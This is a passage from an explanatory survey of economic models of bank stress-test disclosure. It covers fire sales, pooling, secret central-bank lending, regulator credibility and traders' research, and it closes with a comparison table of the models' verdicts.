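Two later papers place this odd pattern within a general theory of persuasion. In *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences*, Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2022) describe Goldstein and Leitner's rule as "single-dipped". The regulator groups the weakest banks it wants to save with the strongest, then the next weakest with the next strongest, and so on. The banks at both extremes get the most funding. In the example, the four passing banks range in value from 0.7 to 1.4, and their prices dip in the middle. From the weakest bank to the strongest, they are 1.05, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.05.

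Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2023) explain in *Persuasion and Matching* when such a pattern is best. They consider an arrangement in which two extreme types share a grade and a type between them gets a better one. Under certain conditions on preferences, the sender can gain by moving some of the extreme types to the better grade and some of the middle type to the worse one, so the original arrangement cannot be the best. The same mathematics applies to gerrymandering, where a party may draw districts that combine its most extreme supporters with similarly extreme opponents.

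They also prove that a sender in this kind of problem never needs to group more than two types together, because the sender can split any larger group into pairs that lead to the same decision. But Kolotilin and colleagues doubt that a real stress test could pool only the weakest and strongest banks.

If the bank worth 0.9 can get a better price by looking like one worth 0.7, it has a reason to throw away 0.2 of its assets. Goldstein and Leitner therefore require that a stronger bank never end up worse off than a weaker one, and they don't allow the regulator to use lotteries. The best rule then has two cutoffs. Banks below the lower cutoff get no insurance, those between the two sell at a common price, and those above the upper cutoff sell for more.

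These restrictions can leave fewer banks safe. In the five-bank example, the regulator could give one passing grade to the banks worth 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. Their average is about 1.13, which is enough to satisfy the strongest of the three. Adding the bank worth 0.7 would lower the average to 1.025, and the strongest would leave. The regulator can therefore guarantee the safety of only three banks instead of four. If the banks' values are far enough apart, no strong bank will accept a price that also covers a weaker one, and full disclosure can be the single best rule.

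### How far the advice about bad times survives

The wording of the main result became more cautious over the years. In the abstracts of 2013 and February 2015, no disclosure was optimal in normal times and partial disclosure was optimal in bad times. By November 2015, the claim about bad times had become "some disclosure is necessary". The abstracts of August 2017 and of the version published in 2018 dropped the contrast between normal and bad times. The published abstract says only that some disclosure is necessary in some cases.

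The May 2018 draft keeps the result. Its introduction still distinguishes "normal" times, when the average bank is above the critical level, from "bad" times, when it is below. The original claim holds in full if banks do not know their own values. If they do, some disclosure may be needed in normal times as well, so the state of the average bank is no longer enough to determine whether disclosure is needed.

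Part of the argument also depends on the cliff at 1. If each bank simply disliked risk, and a small shortfall did only a little more harm than none, banks that did not know their own values would welcome insurance at any average, even 0.7, and silence would be best in bad times too. Goldstein and Leitner acknowledge that when banks do not know their own values, disclosure is useful only if there is a cliff. When banks have private information, disclosure can be useful without one, because strong banks refuse a low common price. The case for disclosure in bad times is therefore strongest where banks face a hard limit, such as a debt due on a fixed date, or know much more than buyers do.

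Even then, the model supports publishing only a few grades in a crisis, each covering banks of different strength, rather than every bank's capital ratio. The regulator in the model reveals what assets are worth now, whereas a real stress test estimates losses in a hypothetical scenario. Goldstein and Leitner reply that stress test results can still affect current values, particularly if a bad result forces a bank to take costly action. They suggest it might be better to announce only what each bank must do, and to require the same action from banks of different strength.

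The model also takes each bank's assets as given, so it leaves out the effect of publication on how much risk banks take.

If no bank is worth as much as 1, no way of grouping them can help, and the regulator needs outside money. Hiding the differences between banks can let the same amount of money help more of them. Suppose one bank is worth 1.2 and another is worth 0.4. The strong bank will accept a price of 1, and the regulator has 0.4 to spend. If the regulator gives it all to the weak bank, buyers can identify that bank and will pay only 0.8 for its shares. If it gives each bank 0.2, the banks are worth 1.4 and 0.6, and buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay 1 for either.

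The American government did something similar when it put capital from its 2008 rescue fund into nine large financial institutions. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, later told the fund's inspector that the nine differed in strength, but that the authorities had chosen a broad group to avoid marking any one bank as weak and causing panic.

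## Theory: coarser or softer tests when the banking system is weak

Bouvard and colleagues, like Goldstein and Leitner, largely leave aside the harm that one bank's bad result can do to the rest of the economy. The case for revealing less in bad times, or for passing more banks, rests mainly on that harm. A bank that fails its test may sell assets into a falling market or stop lending. Depositors at other banks may respond by inspecting their own banks, and a government that has named a weak bank may be unable to pay for its rescue. Some of these dangers are reasons to publish less and others to pass more banks.

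### A test that starts a fire sale

Suppose ten banks each hold 100 of the same asset, funded by 92 of debt and 8 of capital, and must keep capital of at least 8 per cent of assets. A stress test finds a loss of 2 at six of them, and the supervisor makes them record it at once. Each of the six now has 6 of capital and 98 of assets, a ratio of 6.1 per cent. To get back to 8 per cent, a bank that cannot raise capital has to cut its assets to 75, so it sells 23 and uses the money to repay debt.

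Together the six banks sell 138. If the price falls 1 per cent for every 50 sold, it drops by about 2.8 per cent. The four sound banks must value their holdings at the new price, so each loses 2.8 of its 8 in capital and its ratio falls to about 5.4 per cent. Each now has to sell about 32, although the test found nothing wrong with it. The six weak banks also fall back to about 5.4 per cent, because the assets they kept have lost value.

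The second wave of sales comes to about 270, nearly twice the first. If nobody intervened, each bank would have less than 3 of its original 100 left after four waves. The test found losses of 12, which left the system with 68 of capital. The selling would destroy almost all of that.

The outcome depends heavily on how many buyers there are. If the price fell only 1 per cent for every 200 sold, the sound banks would drop to 7.4 per cent, and each wave of selling would be about half the size of the one before. The argument is therefore strongest when the banks hold similar assets and the usual buyers are short of money.

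*Price mediated contagion through capital ratio requirements with VWAP liquidation prices* (2019) describes fire sales of this kind as an unintended consequence of capital rules. In the simulations of *Playing with Fire?* (2024), crises come mostly from the automatic and immediate liquidation of banks that break the capital rule, and less from trading by other banks. The paper suggests moving those banks' assets into a separate vehicle that sells them gradually.

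The regulator in the example has several alternatives to immediate sales.

| Response | New capital | Sold in the first wave | Weak banks' ratio afterwards | Sound banks' ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce 8% at once, without new capital | 0 | 138 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Lower the minimum to 6% | 0 | 0 | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| Each weak bank raises 2 | 12 | 0 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Every bank raises 2 before the test | 20 | 0 | 8.0% | 9.8% |

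The table omits secrecy because secrecy alone would not help. If the regulator hid the names of the six banks but privately ordered them to restore their ratios within a month, they would still sell 138. They would sell nothing if it published every figure but lowered the minimum to 6 per cent. The fire-sale argument therefore mainly supports leniency. It also supports publishing less when outsiders enforce the ratio themselves, for example when lenders refuse to renew loans to any bank they know is below 8 per cent.

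The main objection to leniency is that it delays recapitalisation. If the regulator lowers the minimum and the asset then loses another 7 per cent of its value, the six weak banks become insolvent. They would have survived with 2 more of capital each. Raising this capital, 12 in total, would also have prevented the fire sale. Leniency is therefore better only if nobody will supply the capital or if the losses are likely to reverse.

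### Capital first, then a revealing test

Orlov, Zryumov and Skrzypacz model a regulator that sets capital requirements and decides what to reveal at the same time. Their advice changed between versions. In *Design of Macro-prudential Stress Tests* (2017), the test provides information about how correlated banks' portfolios are, and capital cushions banks in a fire sale. When systemic risk is low, each bank's capital requirement reflects everything the regulator has found. When systemic risk is high, the regulator pools the information and makes all banks hold precautionary liquidity.

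The last row of the table roughly illustrates this policy. The regulator orders all ten banks to raise 2 without saying which six have the losses. Together they raise 20 when 12 would have been enough, and the sound banks hold more capital than they need. Orlov and colleagues likewise find that strong banks often have to hold excess capital when systemic risk is high, and that the weak banks determine how much the regulator can reveal.

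The published version, *The Design of Macroprudential Stress Tests* (2023), covers both risks common to all banks and risks particular to one. If the regulator can run only one test, the best scenario is harsh enough to fail every weak bank and some strong ones. Failing some strong banks limits the stigma that outsiders attach to failure.

For example, suppose 60 strong banks have shares worth $110 and 40 weak banks have shares worth $70. If only the weak banks fail the test, investors will pay $70 for the shares of a bank that fails. If 20 strong banks fail as well, the average value of a failing bank's shares rises to about $83, so the weak banks can raise capital on better terms. The 20 strong banks bear the cost, because they sell shares for less than they are worth to raise money they do not need.

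This is also pooling, but here the regulator fails some strong banks, whereas in the earlier examples it passed some weak ones. Investors can be sure that a bank that passes is strong, although they learn less from a failing grade. The test is less informative than one that separates strong banks from weak ones exactly, but it is also harder to pass, so the result supports a tougher test rather than an easy one.

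Orlov and colleagues find that a sequence works better than any single test. Under conditions they call natural, the regulator should first have all banks raise capital as a precaution and then run a stress test that only weak banks fail. They compare the first step to the American rescue fund of 2008 and the second to the stress test of 2009, and they say their results also help explain the Federal Reserve's decision to test banks twice in 2020.

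In the ten-bank example, the first step gives every bank 10 of capital on assets of 102. The regulator can then reveal the losses without starting a fire sale, because the weak banks still have 8 per cent capital. If the losses prove larger than expected, only the weak banks fail and have to raise more capital.

The 2017 abstract mentioned the benefit of acting in stages only in its last sentence, but in 2023 it was the main policy result. Taken alone, the 2017 advice was to reveal less when systemic risk is high. Under the 2023 sequence, however, the regulator treats banks alike only until they have more capital, then publishes a revealing test, possibly while the crisis is still going on. Neither version has the regulator respond to high risk by asking for less capital.

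However, this sequence works only if the banks raise enough capital in the first step. If each of the ten banks raised 1 instead of 2, the weak ones would still have to sell about 63 in total after the test. The price would fall by about 1.3 per cent, leaving the sound banks at 7.8 per cent, just below the minimum, so they would have to sell too. Somebody must therefore supply a large amount of capital before anyone has shown that the banks need it, and owners of strong banks have good reason to object.

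### Passing a bad bank to keep it lending

A regulator may also pass a weak bank because it wants the bank to go on lending. Shapiro and Zeng (2024), in *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, study regulators who use softer tests to encourage lending and tougher ones to discourage risk-taking. Banks use each result to judge how strict future tests are likely to be, so the regulator has to consider its reputation as well as the bank it is testing.

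The working version by Shapiro and Zeng (2020) has one bank, which holds insured deposits before each of two tests. The bank enters the first test with a risky loan. Before the second, it can choose either another risky loan or a safe asset. The risky loan earns more on average, but it may be bad, and only the regulator learns whether it is. If the regulator fails the bank, the bank must try to raise enough capital to repay its depositors even if the borrower defaults. Investors take a share of the bank in return for this capital, and the dilution is costly for the existing owners. A bank that expects to fail the second test may therefore choose the safe asset.

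The bank does not know which of three kinds of regulator it faces. A lenient regulator passes every bank, a strict one fails every bank, and the third, which Shapiro and Zeng call strategic, weighs the costs and benefits to society. At the second test, the strategic regulator has no later decision to influence, so it passes a good bank and fails a bad one. At the first test, it may do otherwise to influence the bank's next decision.

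Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the regulator is lenient, a 10 per cent chance that it is strict and an 80 per cent chance that it is strategic. Thirty per cent of risky loans are bad. After failing the first test, the bank will make another risky loan unless it puts the chance that the regulator is strict above 40 per cent.

Suppose the bank expects a strategic regulator to grade honestly. A failing grade then means either that the regulator is strict (probability 10 per cent) or that it is strategic and has found a bad loan (80 per cent × 30 per cent, or 24 per cent). Given a failing grade, the chance that the regulator is strict is 10/34, or about 29 per cent. The bank therefore keeps lending, and a strategic regulator gains nothing by passing a bad bank.

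Now suppose the bank expects a strategic regulator to pass everyone. Only a strict regulator would then fail it, so a failing grade would make the bank switch to the safe asset. A strategic regulator that values future lending highly enough will pass the bad bank to prevent this. The bank's expectation of a soft test is therefore self-fulfilling, as was its expectation of an honest test.

Shapiro and Zeng show that when honest and soft testing are both possible outcomes, society is better off with honest testing. In the example, the bank makes its second risky loan even after an honest test, so a soft test doesn't increase lending, and it leaves a bad bank without new capital.

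Soft grading can increase lending if the bank is more easily discouraged. Suppose it stopped lending whenever it saw more than a 20 per cent chance that the regulator was strict. Even an honest failing grade would then stop it lending, because that chance is 29 per cent after such a grade. A regulator that cared enough about future lending would pass some bad banks to get more of it. Even a regulator that could commit to its grading policy in advance might choose to be soft, though it would avoid getting stuck in the worse of two self-fulfilling outcomes.

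#### When the same reasoning produces a tough test

A strategic regulator that worries about excessive risk may do the reverse and fail a good bank to show that it is not lenient. If a bank expects honest grading and passes, it would put the chance that the regulator is lenient at roughly one in seven. If it instead expects a strategic regulator to fail every bank, it will conclude from a pass that the regulator is lenient and feel free to take more risk. That expectation gives the strategic regulator a reason to fail even good banks, so excessive toughness can be self-fulfilling too.

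Which way the regulator leans depends on the net benefit to society of a risky loan, beyond what the loan itself earns. Shapiro and Zeng write this as

X = B − (1 − α)[γdD + (1 − γ)(ρ − 1)].

B is the wider economic benefit of the loan, and α is the chance that the loan is good. If the loan is bad, capital is unavailable with probability γ, and the bank then defaults with probability d, which costs society D. If capital is available, investors put it into the bank and give up the return of ρ − 1 that they would have earned elsewhere. A high X encourages soft tests and a low X encourages tough ones.

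A crisis can raise or lower X. The crisis may raise B, because companies that lose credit have nowhere else to borrow. It may also raise D, because one more default could set off others. The model therefore supports softer tests in bad times only if the need for credit outweighs the danger of failures.

Its prediction about informativeness is clearer. Honest grading becomes less likely when capital is harder to raise at the time of the first test, whether the regulator tends to be lenient or tough. Suppose a bad bank has a 30 per cent chance of defaulting, a default would cost society 1, including the bank's lost future business, and the capital needed to prevent it would have earned 0.05 elsewhere. Giving the bank a failing grade is then worth 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 if the bank can raise the capital, and nothing if it cannot.

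| Chance that the bank can raise capital | Expected cost of passing a bad bank | Choice if a lenient reputation is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.225 | Fail it |
| 20% | 0.05 | Pass it |

An accurate failing grade does little good when nobody will supply the capital, so the regulator loses little by using the grade to influence the bank's expectations instead. A regulator that wants to discourage risk can also fail a good bank with less harm, since the bank probably won't have to recapitalise needlessly.

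A regulator that wants to encourage lending has less reason to be soft on large, highly connected banks, because passing a bad one risks a more damaging default.

#### How well the lending argument fits a crisis

Shapiro and Zeng say that their model suits annual tests outside crises, when the results are unlikely to cause runs. Their main example of a soft test is the European Union's in 2016. It had no pass mark and found only one bank short of capital, Monte dei Paschi di Siena, which had failed the previous test and which the market already knew was in distress. An exception to one of the rules made Deutsche Bank's capital look higher. Shapiro and Zeng suggest that the slow recovery had led European authorities to put more weight on lending.

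The model is mainly about leniency. The regulator uses its findings to decide whether a bank needs capital, and since deposits are insured, it does not have to worry about what depositors will learn. The loss of information is a by-product of leniency, and a regulator could partly avoid it by publishing detailed figures while requiring little new capital.

A real supervisor would also be more likely to soften a test by choosing a mild scenario than by passing a bank it knew to be bad. Parlatore and Philippon point out that theories of disclosure have not covered how to design stress scenarios. In their view, these theories describe reviews of banks' asset quality more than stress tests.

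The reputation mechanism may also be weaker in practice because supervisors test dozens of banks at once. A bank can judge how strict they are from all the results, so passing one bad bank would do little to change its view. How much lending a soft test would save is uncertain too. Several studies that Shapiro and Zeng cite found that tested American banks cut back on risky loans, but two of them found no change in total lending, perhaps because other lenders filled the gap. If other lenders do fill the gap, B is small and the case for soft tests is weak.

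The published article identifies loss of credibility as a drawback of manipulating tests. Shapiro and Zeng add that banks may distort their lending in anticipation of how the regulator will design the test. Lost credibility would be especially harmful if a panic followed, because a supervisor who had passed bad banks in calmer years to encourage lending might not be believed when naming the sound ones.

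### Hiding which banks have borrowed

Gorton and Ordoñez see a danger in investors starting to examine banks one by one. In *Fighting Crises with Secrecy* (2020), they argue that hiding the names of banks that take emergency loans from a central bank can protect both those banks and the ones that have not borrowed.

In the 2016 version, *Fighting Crises*, each bank has only one depositor, who worries about the quality of the assets backing his money. In most other theories of runs, a depositor leaves because he fears that others will. A run in this model means that depositors pay to inspect their banks' assets and withdraw if the assets turn out to be bad. Gorton and Ordoñez think of these depositors as large institutions that lend to banks against collateral.

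Suppose each bank invests 100 of its depositor's money in a project that fails one time in ten. If the project fails, the depositor has a claim on the bank's other assets, which are either good or worthless. He can pay 2 to find out which. The information is valuable only if the assets are bad and the project fails, so inspection is worth its cost if

(1 − p)(1 − q)K > 2,

where p is the chance that the assets are good, q is the chance that the project succeeds and K is the amount invested.

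In normal times p is 0.9. Inspection is worth 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1, so depositors don't inspect, and even banks with bad assets can finance their projects. When a fall in house prices cuts p to 0.7, inspection is worth 3, so depositors start inspecting and the 30 per cent of banks with bad assets lose their funding. A bank can discourage inspection by investing only 67, which lowers the value of inspection to 2, but it gives up a third of its investment.

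The central bank can respond by lending government bonds to banks in exchange for some of their doubtful assets. Suppose the fifth of banks with the worst prospects accept. Each remaining bank then has a 75 per cent chance of having good assets. If the central bank keeps the names secret, a depositor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that his bank still has its old assets and, if so, a 25 per cent chance that they are bad. Inspection is now worth 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, just low enough that he doesn't inspect.

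If the central bank publishes the names, depositors at the borrowing banks need not worry, because they know that bonds back their money. At the other banks, inspection is worth 0.25 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.5, so depositors there start to inspect. Bonds at a fifth of the banks can therefore protect the whole system only if the names stay secret.

#### Why borrowers keep the secret

A bank that has borrowed could still undermine the policy by showing its depositor the bonds, but stigma prevents this. The bonds are safe, but the bank's willingness to swap its assets for them suggests that those assets are worse than average. That would count against the bank after the crisis, when it has to rely on those assets again. Gorton and Ordoñez therefore argue that the threat of stigma keeps the borrowing secret, whereas the usual view is that central banks use secrecy to protect banks from stigma.

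The central bank uses the haircut to control how many banks borrow. The haircut is the gap between the expected value of a bank's assets and the value of the bonds it receives for them. If the haircut is too large, few banks borrow and depositors go back to inspecting banks. If it is too small, even the strongest banks borrow, which is expensive because the central bank recovers less from failed banks' assets than private owners would, and taxes have to cover the difference.

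Central banks have often acted this way. The Federal Reserve designed several of its emergency lending programmes in 2007 and 2008 to hide who was borrowing. A review for the Bank of England, which Gorton and Ordoñez quote, judged that the Bank was right to keep its emergency lending secret in 2008. Nineteenth-century American clearinghouses, which vouched for their members, also hid the names of banks that borrowed from them in a panic.

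#### The limits of secrecy

This is an argument for releasing less information. It has little to do with leniency, since nobody grades the banks and the central bank does not examine the quality of the assets it accepts. It applies to stress tests because publishing a list of weak banks would show depositors which ones to examine, and so would undo the pooling that secret lending had achieved.

However, secrecy works only alongside public support. At a p of 0.7, secrecy alone would leave the value of inspection at 3, above its cost of 2, and the run would go ahead. The central bank stops the run by replacing some of the doubtful assets with safe ones. The policy also depends on the cost of inspection. If depositors could inspect a bank for 1 instead of 2, they would do so even after a fifth of the banks had secretly borrowed.

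The model also assumes away most of the harm from delay. The crisis lasts one period, after which conditions always return to normal and the model randomly assigns each bank good or bad assets again. Weaker banks are still more likely to get bad assets, but a bank whose assets are bad during the crisis only needs to survive until the crisis ends. That may describe a panic over assets whose prices later recover. But if the losses are permanent, secrecy keeps insolvent banks open, and their owners may gamble with depositors' money because they have little of their own left to lose.

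Secrecy may also be hard to maintain. Bloomberg and Fox News sued the Federal Reserve for the borrowers' names. In the American Economic Association article *Quietly preventing a bank run* (2020), Ordoñez accepted that secrecy might encourage banks to take more risk and politicians to seek more discretion over public money. He argued that governments should deal with those incentives directly instead of giving up secrecy.

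Favoring secret lending does not rule out publishing stress tests. In *Stress for Success*, a review of former Treasury secretary Timothy Geithner's memoir of the crisis, Gorton says the emergency loans needed to be anonymous but that the stress tests revealed information that may have helped restore confidence. The two policies can be compatible if the support comes first, as Orlov and colleagues recommend.

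### When the government cannot afford a rescue

The strength of public finances can also determine how much a regulator should reveal. In *Runs versus Lemons* (2017), Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon describe a government that can reduce adverse selection, which can freeze credit, by disclosing more about banks, but may cause runs if it identifies the weak ones. A government with strong finances can publish informative results and guarantee deposits if runs begin. One with weak finances may have to reveal less and subsidise credit to keep the market open. It can then spend more on average than the stronger government, whose disclosures may revive lending without a bailout. This is an argument for less information, not for a lower pass mark, and it applies only while the government lacks a credible backstop. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues assume that the government knows no more than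 investors about how many banks are sound, so investors can infer nothing from its decision to reveal less. In practice, they may suspect that it is hiding something. *Banking's Final Exam* argues that when money for recapitalisation is in doubt, investors can reasonably suspect supervisors of understating the shortfalls they publish, for fear of revealing problems that they cannot yet solve. Even an honest report of small losses may then fail to reassure investors.

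## Theory: why the models disagree

In Pereira's model, the regulator can lie, and the advice on how much to reveal in bad times depends on how much the regulator loses by lying. The advice also changes in other economists' models, where a run builds up over many months, banks choose their investments with the test in mind, or share traders study the banks that pass.

### A regulator that can lie

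*Rollover risk and the social value of credibility* (Pereira, 2016) starts from the run model of Bouvard and colleagues. In the earlier example, sound banks earn 10 per cent, weak ones earn 2 per cent, and investors stay with unnamed banks only if they think at least 62.5 per cent of those banks are sound. Before the test, investors consider every share of sound banks from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely.

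The regulator can name the sound banks or publish only the share of banks that are sound. It can't falsify the detailed figures for a single bank, because outsiders could check them. It can inflate the share, but risks a fine, dismissal or a damaged reputation. The higher the expected penalty, the more credible the regulator is.

Suppose the regulator considers overstating the share of sound banks by 25 percentage points as bad as losing 1 percentage point of the banking system's return. If half the banks are sound, claiming that 75 per cent are sound does harm equal to 1 point of return but saves weak banks that earn 1 point, so the regulator is no better or worse off. The regulator therefore names the banks when fewer than half are sound, claims 75 per cent when the true share is between 50 and 75 per cent, and reports the true share when it is higher. Investors who hear "75 per cent" know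 that the true share averages 62.5 per cent, which is just enough to make them stay.

Now suppose the penalty for lying is only a quarter as large. Even if no bank were sound, a regulator that claimed all of them were would lose 1 point but avoid losing 2. Investors know this regulator would lie whatever it found, so they ignore the total, return to their initial guess of 50 per cent, and run. The regulator has to publish bank-by-bank results even when nearly every bank is sound, because investors would believe nothing else it published.

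| Cost of inflating the total by 100 points | Regulator names banks when the sound share is below | System's average return |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Any level (it always names them) | 5.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 50% | 5.25% |
| Unlimited | 62.5% | 5.1% |

A regulator that sometimes lies can thus do more good than one that can never lie. At a cost of 2, it follows the rule that a regulator able to commit would choose in the 2012 model. Pereira also concludes in the published version that society would choose an intermediate level of credibility. Aiming for that level is risky because a regulator that falls just short of it ends up in the table's top row. The figures also assume that investors settle on the most favourable of several possible outcomes.

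If a regulator with little credibility can falsify individual results too, it passes the same number of banks in every state. Suppose it always passes 75 out of 100. When only 30 are sound, 45 weak banks pass, and when 90 are sound, 15 sound banks fail. Averaged over all possible states, a passing bank has a 62.5 per cent chance of being sound. Investors would stop believing in a pass if the regulator passed more banks in good times.

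### When silence goes on for months

In Pereira's model, investors decide only once whether to stay. *Disclosures, Rollover Risk, and Debt Runs* (Carré, 2019) models a bank that must keep renewing its short-term debt until its long-term asset pays out. The asset can switch between a good and a bad state, and a forced sale destroys part of its value.

If the regulator always sees the asset and reports on it, creditors run when it turns bad. If nobody ever sees it, creditors gradually become less sure that it is still good and charge more interest, so the debt grows. They run on a date that anyone could have calculated at the start, unless the asset pays out first.

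With Carré's main settings, the asset has a 3 per cent chance of switching state and a 15 per cent chance of paying out in each period, and a forced sale loses 15 per cent of its value. The transparent bank then suffers a run about 15 per cent of the time. If the opaque bank's creditors would give up after 13 periods, the chance that the asset has not paid out by then is 0.85 to the power of 13, or 12 per cent, so opacity makes a run less likely.

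Opacity also makes a run more wasteful. After 13 periods the opaque bank's asset still has a 72 per cent chance of being good. If the asset pays 100 in the good state and nothing in the bad one, selling it early wastes about 10, compared with about 2 for an asset known to be bad. The expected waste is 1.2 under opacity and 0.3 under transparency. If the bank had started with so little debt that its creditors would wait 25 periods, opacity would bring the chance of a run under 2 per cent and the expected waste to about 0.15, both lower than under transparency.

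Carré calculates when full opacity causes less expected waste than full transparency. There are four conditions, each with a threshold that depends on the other settings:

- The asset must be unlikely enough to switch state.
- It must be likely enough to pay out soon.
- A forced sale must recover a large enough share of its value.
- The bank's initial debt must be low enough.

The probability of a run has thresholds of the same kind. Carré's 2021 version of *Disclosures, Rollover Risk, and Debt Runs* splits the first condition into two, requiring that a good asset be likely to stay good and that a bad one be likely to recover. "Strong fundamentals" therefore include low debt and a ready market for the bank's assets as well as good loans. This result no longer appears in the abstract of the published version (Carré, 2022).

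It does keep the advice that a regulator should usually commit to publishing whatever it learns. A regulator free to choose will hide bad news, so creditors grow suspicious of silence. Suppose the regulator learns the asset's quality half the time and has published nothing for five periods. Creditors still see an 87 per cent chance that the asset is good if the law requires the regulator to publish what it learns, but only a 35 per cent chance if it can hide bad news. In the second case, they may run on a sound bank just because the regulator had nothing to report.

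Hiding bad news keeps the bank's interest costs lower at first, but in the 2019 simulations compulsory publication reduces the chance of a run from 16 to 14 per cent. In the 2021 version, the opposite holds only when the regulator's average chance of seeing the asset at least once during the asset's life is below about 2 per cent.

Carré compares permanent rules and leaves rules that change with the economy for future work. The model supports more disclosure in bad times only in the sense that transparency suits weak banks better than strong ones.

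### Banks that invest to suit the test

In the models discussed so far, banks do not choose their investments with the test in mind. In *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*, Dogra and Rhee (2017) study what happens when the test misjudges banks that are sound but unusual.

Suppose 100 genuine banks each choose between two projects. A standard project pays off in a familiar kind of future, which has a 60 per cent chance. A diversifying project pays off only in the other kind. Investors want some income in both futures, and society would do best with 60 standard banks and 40 diversifying ones. But the regulator's models cover only the familiar future, so its test can identify the standard banks but cannot distinguish the diversifying ones from bad banks, whose projects never pay. An unknown number of bad banks enters after the genuine banks have chosen. Every bank must then borrow half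 of what a successful project pays.

Suppose that fear of being mistaken for a bad bank has already raised the number of standard banks to 70.

| Bad banks | Standard bank's profit: silence → publication | Diversifying bank's profit: silence → publication | Immediate effect of publication on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.60 → 0.67 | None |
| 40 | 0.26 → 0.36 | 0.40 → 0.17 | None |
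| 150 | 0 → 0.36 | 0 → 0 | Gain |

With 10 bad banks, most of the banks the test does not identify are diversifying. Investors value them highly because few banks pay off in the second kind of future. Publication therefore rewards diversification as long as there are fewer than about 17 bad banks.

With 40 bad banks, more than half of the unrecognised banks are bad, and lenders charge all of them more. But lenders still lend to every bank, so publication saves no money and only transfers profit from diversifying banks to standard ones. Banks that foresee this will choose the standard project.

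With 150 bad banks, investors ration credit to every bank if the results are not published. Publishing the results gets the standard banks full funding and reduces the money wasted on bad ones. When there are enough bad banks, this gain outweighs the damage to diversification. The best rule to set in advance is therefore to publish when bad banks are few or very numerous, but not in between.

The last column shows that publishing never reduces welfare once banks have chosen their projects. With slightly more than 50 bad banks, publishing at that point brings a small gain, even though the best rule set in advance is not to publish. The regulator is therefore tempted to publish too much, unlike in Bouvard and colleagues' model, where it is tempted to publish too little.

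Dogra and Rhee also consider fire sales. Banks ignore the harm their sales do to others, so diversification is worth more to society than to investors, and the regulator should publish less often. Letting some bad banks pass may also help, because it raises the average quality of the banks that fail and so reduces the penalty for being unusual.

The main result still holds in the published version, Rhee and Dogra's *Stress tests and model monoculture* (2024). There is also evidence that banks shift towards portfolios that do well in the test. Bräuning and Fillat (2025) find in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* that stress testing has made the largest American banks' portfolios more alike since 2012, largely because banks cut back on loans that do badly in the tests. But a bad result can also affect how much capital a bank must hold, so banks might have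 done the same if the results had stayed secret.

### Traders who check the banks that pass

Ding, Guembel and Ozanne (2024), in *Market Information in Banking Supervision*, model what happens after the publication of stress test results. A speculator decides how much to spend on researching a bank, then trades its shares. Creditors look at the share price before deciding whether to renew their loans.

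If a bank fails the test, creditors refuse to lend and its shares become worthless even if it was sound, so nobody can profit from finding out that the test was wrong. When a bank passes, its shares are worth more if it is sound, so investors can profit from researching it. Investors can therefore catch weak banks that passed by mistake but can't rescue sound banks that failed by mistake, so the supervisor should pass more of the doubtful banks.

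Suppose a sound bank turns each unit it borrows into 1.67 on average, while a weak bank loses everything. Lending to a bank is worthwhile if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of being sound, so the supervisor would set the pass mark at 60 per cent if there were no speculators. At one plausible cost of research, the presence of speculators lowers the best pass mark to about 55 per cent.

The test should also have only one passing grade. If the supervisor split that grade in two, banks with the lower pass would pay more interest, which would leave less for shareholders and so less reason to research those banks. Banks with the higher pass would be so obviously sound that research would reveal little.

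The basic model has no business cycle. A coarse, lenient test is best in it whenever returns make lending to sound banks worthwhile, but how lenient depends on the return. If a sound bank's return rises from 1.67 to 2, the best pass mark falls from about 55 to 41 per cent. Some of that fall would happen even without speculators, because denying credit to a sound bank forgoes a larger return. The test should therefore be easier when banks' prospects are better, which contradicts the argument for softer tests in a crisis.

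In extensions of Ding and colleagues' model, the best test also depends on other conditions. If banks already have so much debt that creditors refuse some loans that would benefit society, the supervisor may need a higher pass mark than it would without speculators. Passing banks can then borrow cheaply enough for their shares to be worth researching. In another extension, the supervisor has private information and can close or fund banks itself. If creditors would refuse to lend without good news, and intervention is cheap but not free, the best test is completely uninformative. If creditors would lend anyway, the test should be lenient but informative.

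The argument also depends on traders being able to act on what they find. During the crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators restricted short selling of bank shares, a way of betting that their prices will fall. Such restrictions weaken the case for leniency because they make it harder for traders to expose a weak bank that has passed the test.

### The models side by side

| Model | What "bad times" means | Who reads the result | What a bad result triggers | Can the regulator commit? | Verdict |
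|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouvard and colleagues | Few banks are sound | Short-term investors | A run on that bank | Not in the main case | Name banks in bad times, stay silent in good ones |
| Goldstein and Leitner | The average bank lacks the cash it needs | Buyers of bank assets | The bank can't sell at a price that saves it | Yes | Reveal part of the results in bad times |
| Orlov and colleagues | Banks may all lose money together | Investors who supply capital | The bank must raise capital | Yes | Raise capital at all banks, then run a revealing test |
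| Shapiro and Zeng | New capital is scarce | The bank itself | The bank must try to raise capital | No | Grades become less honest, and may be softer or tougher |
| Gorton and Ordoñez | Banks' assets look doubtful | Large depositors | Inspection, then withdrawal | Yes, because stigma keeps borrowers quiet | Hide which banks borrowed |
| Faria-e-Castro and colleagues | The state can't afford a rescue | Depositors and investors | A run, unless the state guarantees deposits | Yes | Reveal more only with a strong backstop |
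| Pereira | Few banks are sound | Short-term investors | A run on that bank | No, but lying is costly | Name banks in bad times, or always if credibility is low |
| Carré | Assets are shaky or hard to sell, or debt is high | A series of short-term lenders | A run and a forced sale | Compares both cases | Opacity suits only strong banks; usually commit to publish |
| Dogra and Rhee | Many banks are bad | Bond investors | Dearer or rationed credit | Yes | Publish when bad banks are few or very many |
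| Ding and colleagues | Creditors refuse to lend without good news | Share traders and creditors | Loss of funding, and no research by traders | Yes | Coarse, lenient test; uninformative if banks are weak and intervention is cheap |

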